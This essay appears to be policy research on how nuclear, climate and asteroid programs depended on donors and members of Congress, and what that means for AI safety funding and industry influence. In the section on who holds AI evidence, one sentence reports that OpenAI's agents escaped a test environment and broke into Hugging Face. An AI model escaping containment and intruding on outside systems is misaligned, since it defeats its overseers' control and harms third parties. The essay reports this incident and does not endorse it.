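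Both governments found such contacts useful. A 1989 article in Physics Today compared independent scientists to scouts who explore technical ground before government experts move in. Officials often avoided exploring a new idea themselves because it might limit their options. During the 1960s, heads of state began sending messages of support to the annual conference, which made it easier for cautious scientists to accept invitations.

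Personal trust took years to build, and nobody could tell in advance which contacts would matter. American physicists were already meeting Velikhov in 1983 and 1984, before Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Von Hippel (2013) recalls that they did not know Velikhov was one of Gorbachev's advisers. If they had waited until they knew he was influential, they would have lost more than a year of acquaintance with him. A funder reviewing the meetings in 1984 would have seen few results.

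### Eaton, respectability and age

Relying on a few people also caused trouble. Eaton paid for the first two conferences and supported some later ones, but he spoke publicly about them as part of his own campaign for peace. In a 1958 television interview he likened the FBI to the Gestapo. The Ford Foundation refused Pugwash a grant, partly because it considered the conferences too political and partly because it thought Eaton was already paying for them. In 1960, the year the Soviet Union gave Eaton its Lenin Peace Prize, the American members announced that he would no longer be a sponsor.

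A Senate subcommittee nevertheless published a study in May 1961 claiming that communists had exploited the conferences, and devoted 12 pages of it to Eaton. By then senior science advisers to the Kennedy administration were taking part, which protected the American scientists from some of the criticism.

Pugwash's respectability also had a drawback. By the 1960s, the American and Soviet delegates took nuclear deterrence as their starting point, which some Japanese members, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, saw as a betrayal of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Their objection had merit, but if Pugwash had refused to discuss deterrence, it would probably have lost the members who had access to governments.

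Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Evangelista and colleagues describe Pugwash as little known at the time, partly because its members had so often avoided publicity. By then Rotblat was 87, and the Cold War, which had made a private channel to Moscow so valuable, was over. The award honored past work and gave the public no new reason to pay attention.

### The MacArthur Foundation's exit

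Research groups and think tanks working on nuclear risk also came to depend on a few donors. Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, credits the MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York with sustaining the field year after year. MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges* puts the foundation's contribution at $460 million over three decades.

In late 2020 the MacArthur Foundation reviewed its nuclear program and decided to end it earlier than planned. The foundation had given the program ambitious goals and a time limit, and its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* explains that the review concluded the program would not meet those goals in time. Ending work that is going to miss its deadline is a reasonable way to manage a project, but it is poorly suited to a danger with no end date.

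MacArthur gave about $100 million to the field from 2015 to 2020, roughly $17 million a year. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question that cites a database of foundation grants, lists annual totals that average about $52 million from 2016 to 2021. On these figures, MacArthur provided about a third of the money, less than the half that people in the field sometimes mention. The totals also fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $33.5 million in 2020, before MacArthur's exit could have had much effect. Large multi-year grants can distort annual figures, but the exit cannot be the only reason for the decline.

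The MacArthur Foundation made about $30 million in final grants to ease its departure. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports the results, based mainly on interviews with 68 people. Ten core organizations received flexible money to help them adjust, and nearly half found some replacement funding. Most still doubted that they could continue as before. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of color who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The evaluators also found that the same people had led the field for decades and that newcomers struggled to establish themselves. The interviews show how worried people were, but not how many jobs or research programs the field lost.

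### Dialogue and funding in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Carnegie and three other funders started a consortium with $10.2 million to spend over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is $5.1 million a year, less than a third of what MacArthur had been giving annually. Nearly 500 groups and individuals applied in the first round. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the funders found more than $68 million worth of proposals promising and awarded $5.4 million. Axios expected a minimum grant of about $500,000, which would mean about ten grants. The consortium asked for a second round of proposals in May 2026.

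Pugwash still uses the method it used in 1957. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash Dialogue Across Divides* (2025) describes mostly off-the-record meetings between people who represent only themselves. Privacy makes these meetings useful but hard to evaluate, because outsiders may have to wait decades to learn whether anyone in government listened.

Unofficial meetings between scientists may work less well with China than they did with the Soviet Union. Evangelista notes that these meetings were special during the Cold War because unofficial contacts between Americans and Soviets were rare, while Americans and Chinese have many other ways to meet. He also asks whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could act on the scientists' advice if the rest of the security establishment objected. For Russia, he questions whether anyone can revive the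 old coalition of scientists after the invasion of Ukraine. Von Hippel and his co-authors published their account in July 2026 partly to encourage younger physicists to try.

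## Programs that depended on a few members of Congress

Pugwash owed its start to Cyrus Eaton's money and Joseph Rotblat's work. Many US government programs on long-horizon risks also seemed to depend on a few people. Several of these people were legislative champions, members of Congress who repeatedly use their time and influence to support one program. How much a champion can do depends heavily on which committees they sit on. The House science committee, for example, can hold hearings and write instructions for NASA but cannot fund it.

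### George Brown and Dana Rohrabacher

George E. Brown Jr., a California Democrat with a physics degree, spent much of his long House career on the science committee. He helped write the National Climate Program Act of 1978 and was a senior member of the committee in 1990, when it told NASA to study the asteroid threat. He became chairman in 1991 and still held the post when David Morrison presented the study's results in 1993.

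In July 1994, while pieces of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 were hitting Jupiter, the committee added language to a NASA bill to request a plan for cataloging the largest Earth-crossing comets and asteroids within ten years. The bill never became law, but NASA commissioned a study anyway. An agency has good reason to follow the wishes of the chairman of the committee that writes its authorizing laws, even when they aren't binding. Because the bill failed and NASA acted anyway, some accounts may call the 1 km goal an order from Congress while others call it NASA's own promise.

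Brown lost the chairmanship when Republicans took control of the House in January 1995. As the committee's senior Democrat, he could still question witnesses and offer amendments, but he no longer decided which hearings to hold. NASA committed to the 1 km goal in May 1998 at a hearing of a subcommittee led by a Republican, Dana Rohrabacher. When Brown died in July 1999, NASA had a public deadline and a small budget for the search. Astronomers reached the goal 11 years later.

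Rohrabacher, also from California, took over the cause. He introduced a bill, named after Brown, for a second survey of smaller asteroids, and Congress included it in the NASA authorization act of 2005. The two men had little else in common. Brown was a liberal and an early opponent of the Vietnam War, while Rohrabacher had written speeches for Ronald Reagan and rejected mainstream climate science.

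Neither man sat on the Appropriations Committee, which largely explains why they got studies, hearings, a deadline and a statute but little money. Asteroid work received only about $4 million a year until 2010.

Rohrabacher and John Culberson both lost their seats in the November 2018 election. Culberson, a Texas Republican, ran the House subcommittee that funds NASA and was a generous supporter of planetary missions. The Planetary Society had to rely less on any one member of Congress, so it began bringing its own members to Washington to lobby their representatives and worked with a bipartisan planetary science caucus that had formed in the House around that time. NASA announced the mission now called NEO Surveyor within a year of Rohrabacher's defeat, and Congress renewed the survey mandate in 2022. It is unclear whether the lobbying caused either decision, but the program evidently no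 longer depended on Rohrabacher.

### The Maryland delegation

Maryland's members of Congress had reason to care about asteroids because the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which managed DART, is in their state and needed work. Senator Barbara Mikulski of Maryland was the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee in 2016, when the Senate drafted the 2017 spending bill that first funded DART without a formal request from NASA.

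Mikulski retired in January 2017, before the bill became law, but Congress still provided the money and added more the next year. Her successor, Chris Van Hollen, joined the Appropriations Committee and had the same laboratory in his state. A member who supports a program because of a local employer is easier to replace than one who supports it out of personal conviction, since whoever wins the seat next will probably have the same interest. But that interest was in building DART, and would not necessarily extend to a telescope built elsewhere or to the asteroid survey once the spacecraft had flown.

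### Al Gore, Tim Wirth and the Hansen hearing

As a student at Harvard, Al Gore heard about carbon dioxide from Roger Revelle. As a Tennessee congressman, he helped organize hearings in 1981 and 1982, when the Reagan administration wanted to cut the Energy Department's carbon dioxide research. The program survived, though the hearings were only one source of pressure to keep it.

Tim Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, arranged the best-known climate hearing. James Hansen had told the Senate energy committee in November 1987 that the world was warming, but few people noticed. Wirth had him testify again on June 23, 1988, during a drought and a heat wave. Hansen said he was 99 percent confident that the warming was not a natural fluctuation, and the *New York Times* put the story on its front page. The witness, the committee and the basic message were the same as in November, so the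 weather and the bolder claim probably made the difference. Wirth could choose the month of the hearing, but he didn't control the weather or what Hansen said.

In 1990 Congress passed the Global Change Research Act, which established a permanent research program across several agencies and required a national climate assessment at least every four years. The program's reported budget reached about $1 billion a year by 1992, although some of that came from relabeling existing projects. The program continued after both Wirth and Gore left Congress in 1993, when Gore became Vice President. The law is still in force, but in April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the scientists who were writing the next assessment.

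Gore's later career also shows how a champion can hurt a cause. In 1997, Gallup found that Democrats and Republicans differed by only a few points on whether the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008, after Gore had run for President and made a famous film about it, the gap was more than 30 points. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied three decades of news coverage and found that statements by prominent Democrats probably did more to turn Republican voters against climate science than organized skeptics did. Gore was only one of those Democrats. The parties were also moving apart on many other subjects, and expensive climate policies would probably have divided them anyway. Still, a cause that voters associate with one party's presidential candidate is likely to struggle when the other party governs.

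### Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar

In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Representative Les Aspin proposed giving it up to $1 billion in aid from the defense budget. They withdrew the plan because many members of Congress thought voters would resent it. Nunn then joined Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, on a narrower bill to help the Soviet Union and its successors secure and destroy their weapons. The Senate passed it 86 to 8 that November.

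Nunn chaired the Armed Services Committee, and the defense budget was large enough to fund a new program with existing money, an advantage Brown and Rohrabacher never had. The law allowed the Pentagon to transfer up to $400 million from other accounts. That made the bill easier to pass but slowed the work, because defense officials had to take the money from projects they already wanted. Some of the transfer authority expired unused. Congress later gave the program its own appropriation.

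Over the next two decades the program helped deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. Nunn left the Senate in 1997, but Lugar stayed until 2013 and defended the program when House Republicans attached conditions or tried to cut it. The program therefore had at least one founder in the Senate for 21 years, which gave it a long time to develop routines, contractors and foreign partners. Russia ended most of the cooperation soon after Lugar left, for its own reasons. The program moved much of its effort to other countries and to biological threats, and it still received about $350 million in fiscal 2024. After inflation, that is around 40 percent of what Congress authorized in 1991.

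Nunn and Lugar gave members of each party a colleague they could follow. The Senate rules that let them build a program also let Jesse Helms use a treaty to abolish ACDA, so a program is at risk from determined opponents as well as from a lack of supporters.

### The fight over the National Center for Atmospheric Research

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) has been in Colorado since the 1960s. On December 16, 2025, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, announced that the National Science Foundation (NSF) would break it up, calling it a source of "climate alarmism". Two days later Colorado's Democratic senators, Michael Bennet and John Hickenlooper, placed a hold on a large spending package until Congress added language to protect the center.

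A hold is a senator's notice that he will object to moving ahead by unanimous consent, the way the Senate handles most of its business. The leaders can overcome a hold, but doing so takes days of procedure and usually 60 votes. In December they did not have enough time. Senators left for recess that night without advancing the five-bill package, as Picon (2025) reported in *Senate leaves without funding deal after Dems demand climate money*.

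The center also had some Republican support. Colorado Representatives Joe Neguse, a Democrat, and Jeff Hurd, a Republican, circulated a letter defending it, according to E&E News' *Colorado lawmakers challenge Trump’s plan to dismantle NCAR*. In January 2026, Neguse proposed an amendment citing President Trump's 2026 budget request on the center's importance and stating that NCAR "should continue to be funded and operated".

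Congress did not adopt that protection. The Senate passed a smaller, three-bill package on January 15, as Picon and Willson (2026) reported in *Congress OKs spending package without protecting Colorado research lab*. Both Colorado senators voted no, Hickenlooper after speaking for nearly an hour. The report accompanying the bill called for more oversight of research facilities. Science Societies noted that people assumed this meant NCAR, although the report did not name it.

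The senators' threat had weakened by January because the Senate had time to get around a hold and 82 members wanted the bill. The bill also funded the NSF, which pays for NCAR, so defeating it could have hurt the center the senators were defending. According to The Planetary Society's *NASA is funded. Now what?*, the same package contained almost every budget item that NASA's supporters had spent the previous year fighting for. Those supporters had been campaigning since early 2025, and NASA's spending reaches many states. NCAR's defenders had a month, and they needed more than money, because the NSF could keep spending its research budget while moving NCAR's work elsewhere.

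The plan also divided the center's potential defenders. NCAR's supercomputer is in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and the administration wanted the University of Wyoming to run it. Local jobs are a weaker defense when a neighboring state stands to gain some of them. *Inside the White House Plans for NCAR* (Zhang, 2026) describes emails in which White House budget staff sorted the center into parts to keep, transfer or act against. Weather and water forecasting were among the functions they thought they could defend. They disagreed about an atmospheric chemistry program, which one official listed as useful for weather research and another wanted to target because its findings inform emissions rules.

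NCAR's location in Colorado may even have made it a target. Trump had been attacking the state's governor, Jared Polis, for refusing to release Tina Peters, a former county clerk imprisoned for tampering with election equipment. When CNN asked why the administration had singled out NCAR, a White House spokesperson replied that Coloradans might be better served by a governor who wanted to work with Trump, according to KUNC's *Lawsuit* (2026).

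The center's operator, the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), had more success in court than the senators had in Congress. UCAR, a consortium of more than 100 universities, sued in March 2026, complaining that the NSF had decided to transfer NCAR's supercomputer while it was still asking the public for comments. On June 1 a federal judge blocked the transfer until the case is decided. He found that the NSF had probably acted illegally, because it had given no reason for the decision, and that the quarrel with Colorado might have motivated the decision (Zhang, 2026, *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer*).

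The ruling covered only the supercomputer, and it came after 24 employees had left because of the transfer decision. Others were leaving, some projects had stopped and equipment was for sale (Waldman, 2026, *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center*). In August the Environmental Defense Fund filed a second suit over the plans to end climate programs and close the center's Boulder headquarters (Lotshaw, 2026, *Suit Says 'Animus' Driving Feds' Push To Gut Climate Work*).

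Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. midterms bring new focus to weather and science in Washington* (2026) reports that experts expect them to concentrate on the NSF. Democrats will be able to call hearings and write the spending bills, which Bennet and Hickenlooper could not do while in the minority. But Trump can veto bills, and his appointees will still run the agency.

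### How much the programs owed to their champions

Dreier considers champions in Congress and inside NASA key to the early growth of planetary defense. But he also finds that Congress rarely raised asteroid budgets on its own, and that most increases began with NASA's requests. Both findings can hold if champions mainly made later requests easier to justify. Brown and Rohrabacher secured the studies and the legal duty that NASA officials could cite years later, when the White House became interested in asteroids for its own reasons.

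Morrison remembered very little support outside the science committee in 1993, so Brown was probably hard to replace. By 2005 the field had a completed study, a survey close to its goal and the recent scare over Apophis, so another member could probably have carried the bill, though perhaps not that year. Programs seem to have depended most on individuals at the start, when they had no statute or staff of their own.

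Relying on one member for decades is unwise even if the member is popular. A member with a 90 percent chance of returning after each two-year term has only a 35 percent chance of lasting 20 years. With three such members, the chance that at least one remains is about 72 percent if they leave for unrelated reasons. Rohrabacher and Culberson were both Republicans who lost in the same bad year for their party, so it helps to have supporters from different parties.

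Each of the other protections has limits. A statute kept the asteroid goal in force after its deadline but did not fund a telescope. Local jobs brought money for DART but could not stop the plan to divide NCAR. The Planetary Society can keep campaigning after any member of Congress leaves, but it needs months to organize and a cause its members already like. UCAR is a separate organization with its own lawyers, so it could go to court when its supporters in Congress had run out of options. ACDA's staff had no such organization outside the government, and their director had to negotiate with the administration he worked for.

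## Natural hazards compared with risks made by an industry

Planetary defense has never had an opponent like Jesse Helms, who wanted to abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, or Russell Vought, who wanted to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Congress and the White House often left the asteroid survey short of money, but nobody stood to gain if it failed.

The main objection to drawing lessons for AI safety from asteroids is that no industry creates the asteroid risk. Nobody profits from an impact, so no company has a reason to dispute the estimates. Groups such as weapons laboratories and spacecraft builders do profit from preparing for one, but that gives them a reason to make the danger look large. Anyone with a good enough telescope can also check what astronomers report.

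The rate of asteroid impacts doesn't change in response to policy, apart from the remote chance that somebody misuses deflection technology, whereas AI companies do change their behavior. If a new safety method halves the chance that any one AI system causes a serious accident, and companies respond by running three times as many systems, the expected number of accidents rises by half.

| | Asteroids | Climate change | Nuclear weapons | AI |
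|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the risk? | Nobody | Producers and users of fossil fuels, farmers, loggers | Nine governments | Developers and users |
| Who gains from the activity? | Nobody | Fuel companies and their customers | Governments that want deterrence, weapons makers | Developers, investors and users |
| Do past frequencies predict future risk? | Yes, for most sizes | Partly, since emissions depend on policy | Poorly | Poorly, since the systems keep changing |
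| Who holds the data? | Mostly public archives | Mostly public archives | Governments, often in secret | Mostly developers |
| Who pays the researchers? | Governments | Mostly governments | Governments and foundations | Developers, foundations and governments |

### What Exxon's scientists predicted

The fossil fuel industry is the most detailed case of how an industry handles bad news about its product, because many internal documents are now public. In 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, warned senior managers about global warming. From 1979 to 1982 the company used an oil tanker to measure carbon dioxide in the air and the sea, and its scientists worked with academics on climate models. Managers expected governments to consider limits on fossil fuels and wanted Exxon to have a credible voice in the debate. The company cut back the research in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell.

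In 2023 Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, tested how accurate the company's predictions were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 journal papers and found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models that the company's scientists had built or run, usually with academics, and the scientists took the other four from outside research.

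A projection passed the test if its rate of warming matched the observed rate, within the margin of error, up to 2019 or the projection's last year. Ten of the 16 passed. But a good climate model can still project the wrong warming if it assumes the wrong emissions, so Supran and colleagues also tested how much warming each projection gave for the amount of extra heat trapped. For example, if a model assumes 2 extra watts per square meter and projects 1°C of warming, it implies 1.85°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts. If the real figures are 1.6 watts and 0.8°C, they also imply 1.85°C, so the model's only error was in its assumed emissions. On this second test, 12 of the 16 passed.

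The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, about the same as independent models of the period. Each also received a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming no warming. The company's own models averaged 72 percent. The projections James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

These figures need some caution. Projections with wide margins of error pass more easily, and several of the 16 are versions of one model with different emissions. Supran and Oreskes have given expert help to some of the cities and states suing oil companies. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which has publicly accused ExxonMobil of misleading people about the climate, helped pay for the work of Supran and colleagues. But the documents are public, so a skeptic can repeat the comparison.

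The company's public statements were very different. Its scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, but in 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that the world lacked "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions".

ExxonMobil responded in 2023 that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and cited a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge cleared it of misleading investors. That case was about how the company had accounted for the cost of future climate rules, so it did not settle whether the company had misled the public about science. According to the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran called the results the "nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's claim that it had been falsely accused.

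The evidence that Exxon misled the public is stronger than the evidence that it hid a discovery nobody else had made. Exxon's scientists knew about as much as other climate scientists. Five of the company's 12 documents containing projections were journal papers, and academics had reached similar results.

### The Global Climate Coalition

In June 1989, a year after Hansen's testimony, the National Association of Manufacturers formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose mandatory limits on emissions. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, reconstructs the coalition's history from tax records, archives, interviews and 842 press mentions. The coalition started with 16 organizations and peaked at 79 in 1991. On average, electric utilities and coal, steel and railroad interests made up about 45 percent of its members, and oil and gas about 15 percent.

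The coalition told Congress that the science was uncertain, that limits on emissions would hurt the economy, and that the United States should not act alone. Its first economic study estimated that a 20 percent cut in emissions would raise power costs by 20 percent for industry and 15 percent for households. An author of several later studies has said that much of the cost of doing nothing was deliberately left out of them.

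In an internal memo in December 1995, the Global Climate Coalition's own scientists rejected nearly all the contrarian arguments about climate science. The same month, the IPCC reported a "discernible human influence" on the climate. The coalition still joined critics in publicly accusing Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter behind that finding, of removing statements of uncertainty for political reasons. Governments endorsed the IPCC's report in July 1996, and BP left the coalition that October.

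The coalition did better with arguments about cost and fairness. It worked with Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel on a resolution opposing any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the US economy. The Senate passed the resolution 95 to 0 in July 1997, and a sister group then launched a $13 million publicity campaign. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol that December. The Clinton administration signed it in November 1998 but never asked the Senate to ratify it. The coalition disbanded after President George W. Bush rejected it.

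### Doubt, budgets and delay

Industry opposition can make people doubt findings, reduce research budgets or delay rules. The coalition's attempt to spread doubt failed with the governments that endorsed the IPCC's report. It may have worked better on the American public, but its effect is hard to separate from other possible causes, such as the 2009 emails, which came out around the time belief dropped.

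There is little sign that the coalition reduced research budgets. The federal climate program was growing quickly when the coalition's membership peaked. Because the coalition argued that the science was too uncertain to justify action, it could hardly object to more research, and in 1989 it asked for industry scientists to take part. The Reagan and Trump administrations, which both favored fossil fuels, tried to cut climate research, but it is unclear how much of that the companies wanted.

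The evidence is strongest that the coalition helped delay climate policy. President Clinton's 1993 climate plan relied entirely on voluntary measures, as the coalition had urged, and within a year his administration was finding them inadequate. White House talking points for a 2001 meeting with the coalition said that Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of its input. Grist quotes Brulle as saying that the campaign "achieved enormous success". In his paper, Brulle is more careful and lists other industry groups, large companies and conservative think tanks among the influences on policy. The Senate's 95 to 0 vote also suggests that many senators needed little persuading, and the White House may have credited the coalition for a decision Bush would have made anyway.

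### Who holds the evidence about AI

AI developers can limit independent study of the risks they create in a way that Exxon could not. Anyone could study the atmosphere without the company's permission, and during the Climategate inquiries an outside team rebuilt the global temperature curve from public archives. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased AI model without its developer's permission, and even after release they may not see how the company trained it or what happened in internal tests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that this can leave a developer as both the creator and the main assessor of its technology.

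Many AI safety researchers also work for these companies, with good reason, since the work often needs unreleased models and expensive computers. But their employer can decide which questions they study and which results they publish. Suppose a company runs ten tests, finds serious problems in three and publishes only the other seven. Every published result is true, but outsiders get the wrong impression. Nobody outside the companies can tell how often this happens, because they can't see the unpublished results.

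Safety researchers have a second conflict of interest, because their field gets more money when the danger looks large. This might offset some of their employers' bias, but the two biases do not necessarily cancel out.

The companies have shared some information about safety. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An incident with an outside victim is hard to keep secret, so disclosing it is weaker evidence of openness than disclosing one that nobody else could have noticed. Anthropic let METR examine its research, which is better evidence, though Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative. The Federal Trade Commission has also sent both companies formal demands for information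 about safety incidents, which do not depend on the companies' goodwill.

### Lobbying and election money

From July to September 2026, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI reported spending $2.15 million, $2.11 million and $1.53 million on federal lobbying, a record for each and $5.79 million in total. A watchdog group puts the total at about $7.5 million, because the companies use different accounting methods. For comparison, the Global Climate Coalition recorded spending $8.3 million from 1994 to 2001, not adjusted for inflation, although its members also lobbied for themselves. The AI companies' sums are ordinary for large technology companies. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

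Lobbying totals do not show what the companies asked for. In the spring, Anthropic lobbied on topics including export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says companies want both to deter regulation and to win government support for their growth (PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026)).

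The AI industry is openly divided over elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, wants light federal regulation. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) describes the fund's campaign against Alex Bores, who sponsored a New York bill that would make AI companies publish safety plans and disclose major incidents. The fund argued that such state laws would slow American progress and help China. The Global Climate Coalition had made similar arguments about cost and foreign competition.

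A rival group, Public First, supports stricter rules. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that the group's political arm had raised before the election, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic had also endorsed California's 2025 AI safety law. A company can favor a rule for selfish reasons, for instance because it can afford to comply more easily than smaller rivals, but no major oil company paid for anything comparable in the 1990s.

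NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 won. The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. In the best-known contest, Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million on his side, compared with Leading the Future's $8 million against him.

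The aftermath of the campaign against Bores may matter more than the campaign itself. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the campaign that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. Two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do more harm than good, which gives members of Congress a reason to ignore the industry's money. But opponents of regulation have the easier task. A federal law must pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and get the President's signature, and opponents can block it at any of these steps.

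### The employees' letter and the White House accord

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It initially had 1,134 signers, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signers, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

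They asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a pause. The letter argues that no company or country can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. If one company slows down while its rivals continue, it loses business and the risk hardly falls.

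The letter makes it hard for the signers' employers to claim later that nobody inside saw a danger. But it required little of the companies, because the signers asked the government to develop tools and did not commit any company to use them.

In the White House accord of September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to use an independent outside auditor or evaluator and to put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. The one-page document is voluntary, and President Trump described it as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates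 no new legal duties.

The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's weakness a "giant loophole". Her firm sells AI audits and stands to gain from stricter requirements, but her criticism could still be right.

The closest precedent for the accord is Clinton's 1993 climate plan, which also relied on voluntary action. Anyone could see that plan falling short, because national emissions are fairly easy to estimate from fuel sales. There is no comparable public measure of how well an AI company controls its models, so the accord could fail for longer before outsiders noticed.

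### The case for using the lessons anyway

Climate and nuclear research lasted for decades despite opposition from powerful interests. The IPCC and the Keeling curve both outlasted the industry coalition, and American scientists set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan while the Pentagon derided the idea. Opposition from an industry can therefore delay action for many years without ending the research. But for research meant to prevent harm, such as AI safety, survival is only a partial success.

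A firm may also want safety for its own reasons, since customers avoid unreliable products and a bad accident could bring lawsuits or strict laws. This incentive is stronger for AI companies than it was for oil companies, because investigators may be able to trace an attack to one company's AI agents, whereas nobody can trace a particular flood to one company's gasoline. The incentive is weakest for the largest disasters. If an accident ruined a company worth $1 trillion, its owners would lose that $1 trillion whether or not the accident also did $20 trillion of damage to everyone else.

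Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that AI safety has another advantage because many people in the AI industry admit the danger, whereas few in the fossil fuel industry did for much of the climate movement's history. Exxon's documents weaken that argument, because the company's scientists acknowledged the problem in memos and even in journals, and its executives later contradicted them. AI executives have gone further by warning the public themselves. It would be more embarrassing for them to reverse their position, but they still could, especially in a delay scenario, where disappointing profits could make safety teams look expensive.

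### Which lessons carry over

Some of planetary defense's methods do not work for AI. Astronomers can report what share of the large asteroids they have found, but nobody can estimate how many dangerous failures AI systems might have, and each new model may add more. Reassuring news about AI is also harder to believe, because a developer that calls its own model safe can then sell it, whereas NASA gained nothing by lowering its estimates of the impact danger.

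The lessons about patrons change when an industry creates the risk. The Navy could pay for Roger Revelle's ocean research without harming the research's credibility because the Navy had no stake in the results. An AI company does have a stake, so its funding is a greater threat to credibility when it also controls the data and the decision to publish. Legislators who take up AI safety also need a different kind of help than George Brown, who had to overcome indifference, because they may face a well-funded opponent at the next primary.

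The lessons about grants, budget lines and successors apply whatever the source of the risk. A reviewer who prefers new ideas will be as reluctant to renew funding for a long-running record of AI incidents as for one of carbon dioxide, and a program that depends on one scientist or one funder is equally vulnerable in both fields.

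## What AI safety could borrow if transformative AI is delayed

People planning AI safety work must choose projects without knowing whether transformative AI is two years away or thirty. Toby Ord argues in an essay for Forethought that when experts disagree this much about the date, a plan should cover the whole range. He uses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, since revised, that gave a 28 percent chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next one, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later still. Under that forecast, someone who prepared only for the next term, the most likely period, would have a 65 percent chance of preparing for the wrong one.

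Ord applied this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have much effect. He put the chance that transformative AI would arrive first at 1 in 5, so the book kept about 80 percent of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for early AI.

The result depends heavily on the forecast. Suppose that training new researchers would do three times as much good as a quick project, but only if transformative AI is more than eight years away. Training is then worth 1.8 times as much as the quick project if the chance of earlier arrival is 40 percent, 1.2 times as much if it is 60 percent, and 0.9 times as much if it is 70 percent. Ord wrote before the AI Futures Project published its November 2026 forecasts, and anyone who accepts those forecasts should drop many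 slow projects that he would keep.

### Whether early dates offer more leverage

People who prioritize preparing for early transformative AI argue that if it does come early, few others will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's work counts for more. They also argue that the near future is easier to predict, and that much of the danger may lie in a fast, unprepared transition. If AI is delayed, they can still turn to slower work, but people who planned for a late arrival can't make up the lost time if it comes early.

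Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates by which AI might fully automate its own research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It defines leverage as the good an effort would do if a given date turned out to be right. For work against an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future it protects. The note estimates that this future is worth 30 to 50 percent more if the date is 2035 than if it is 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes an extreme concentration of power less likely. Cutting the risk by 1 percentage point if the date is 2035 would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points if the date is 2027.

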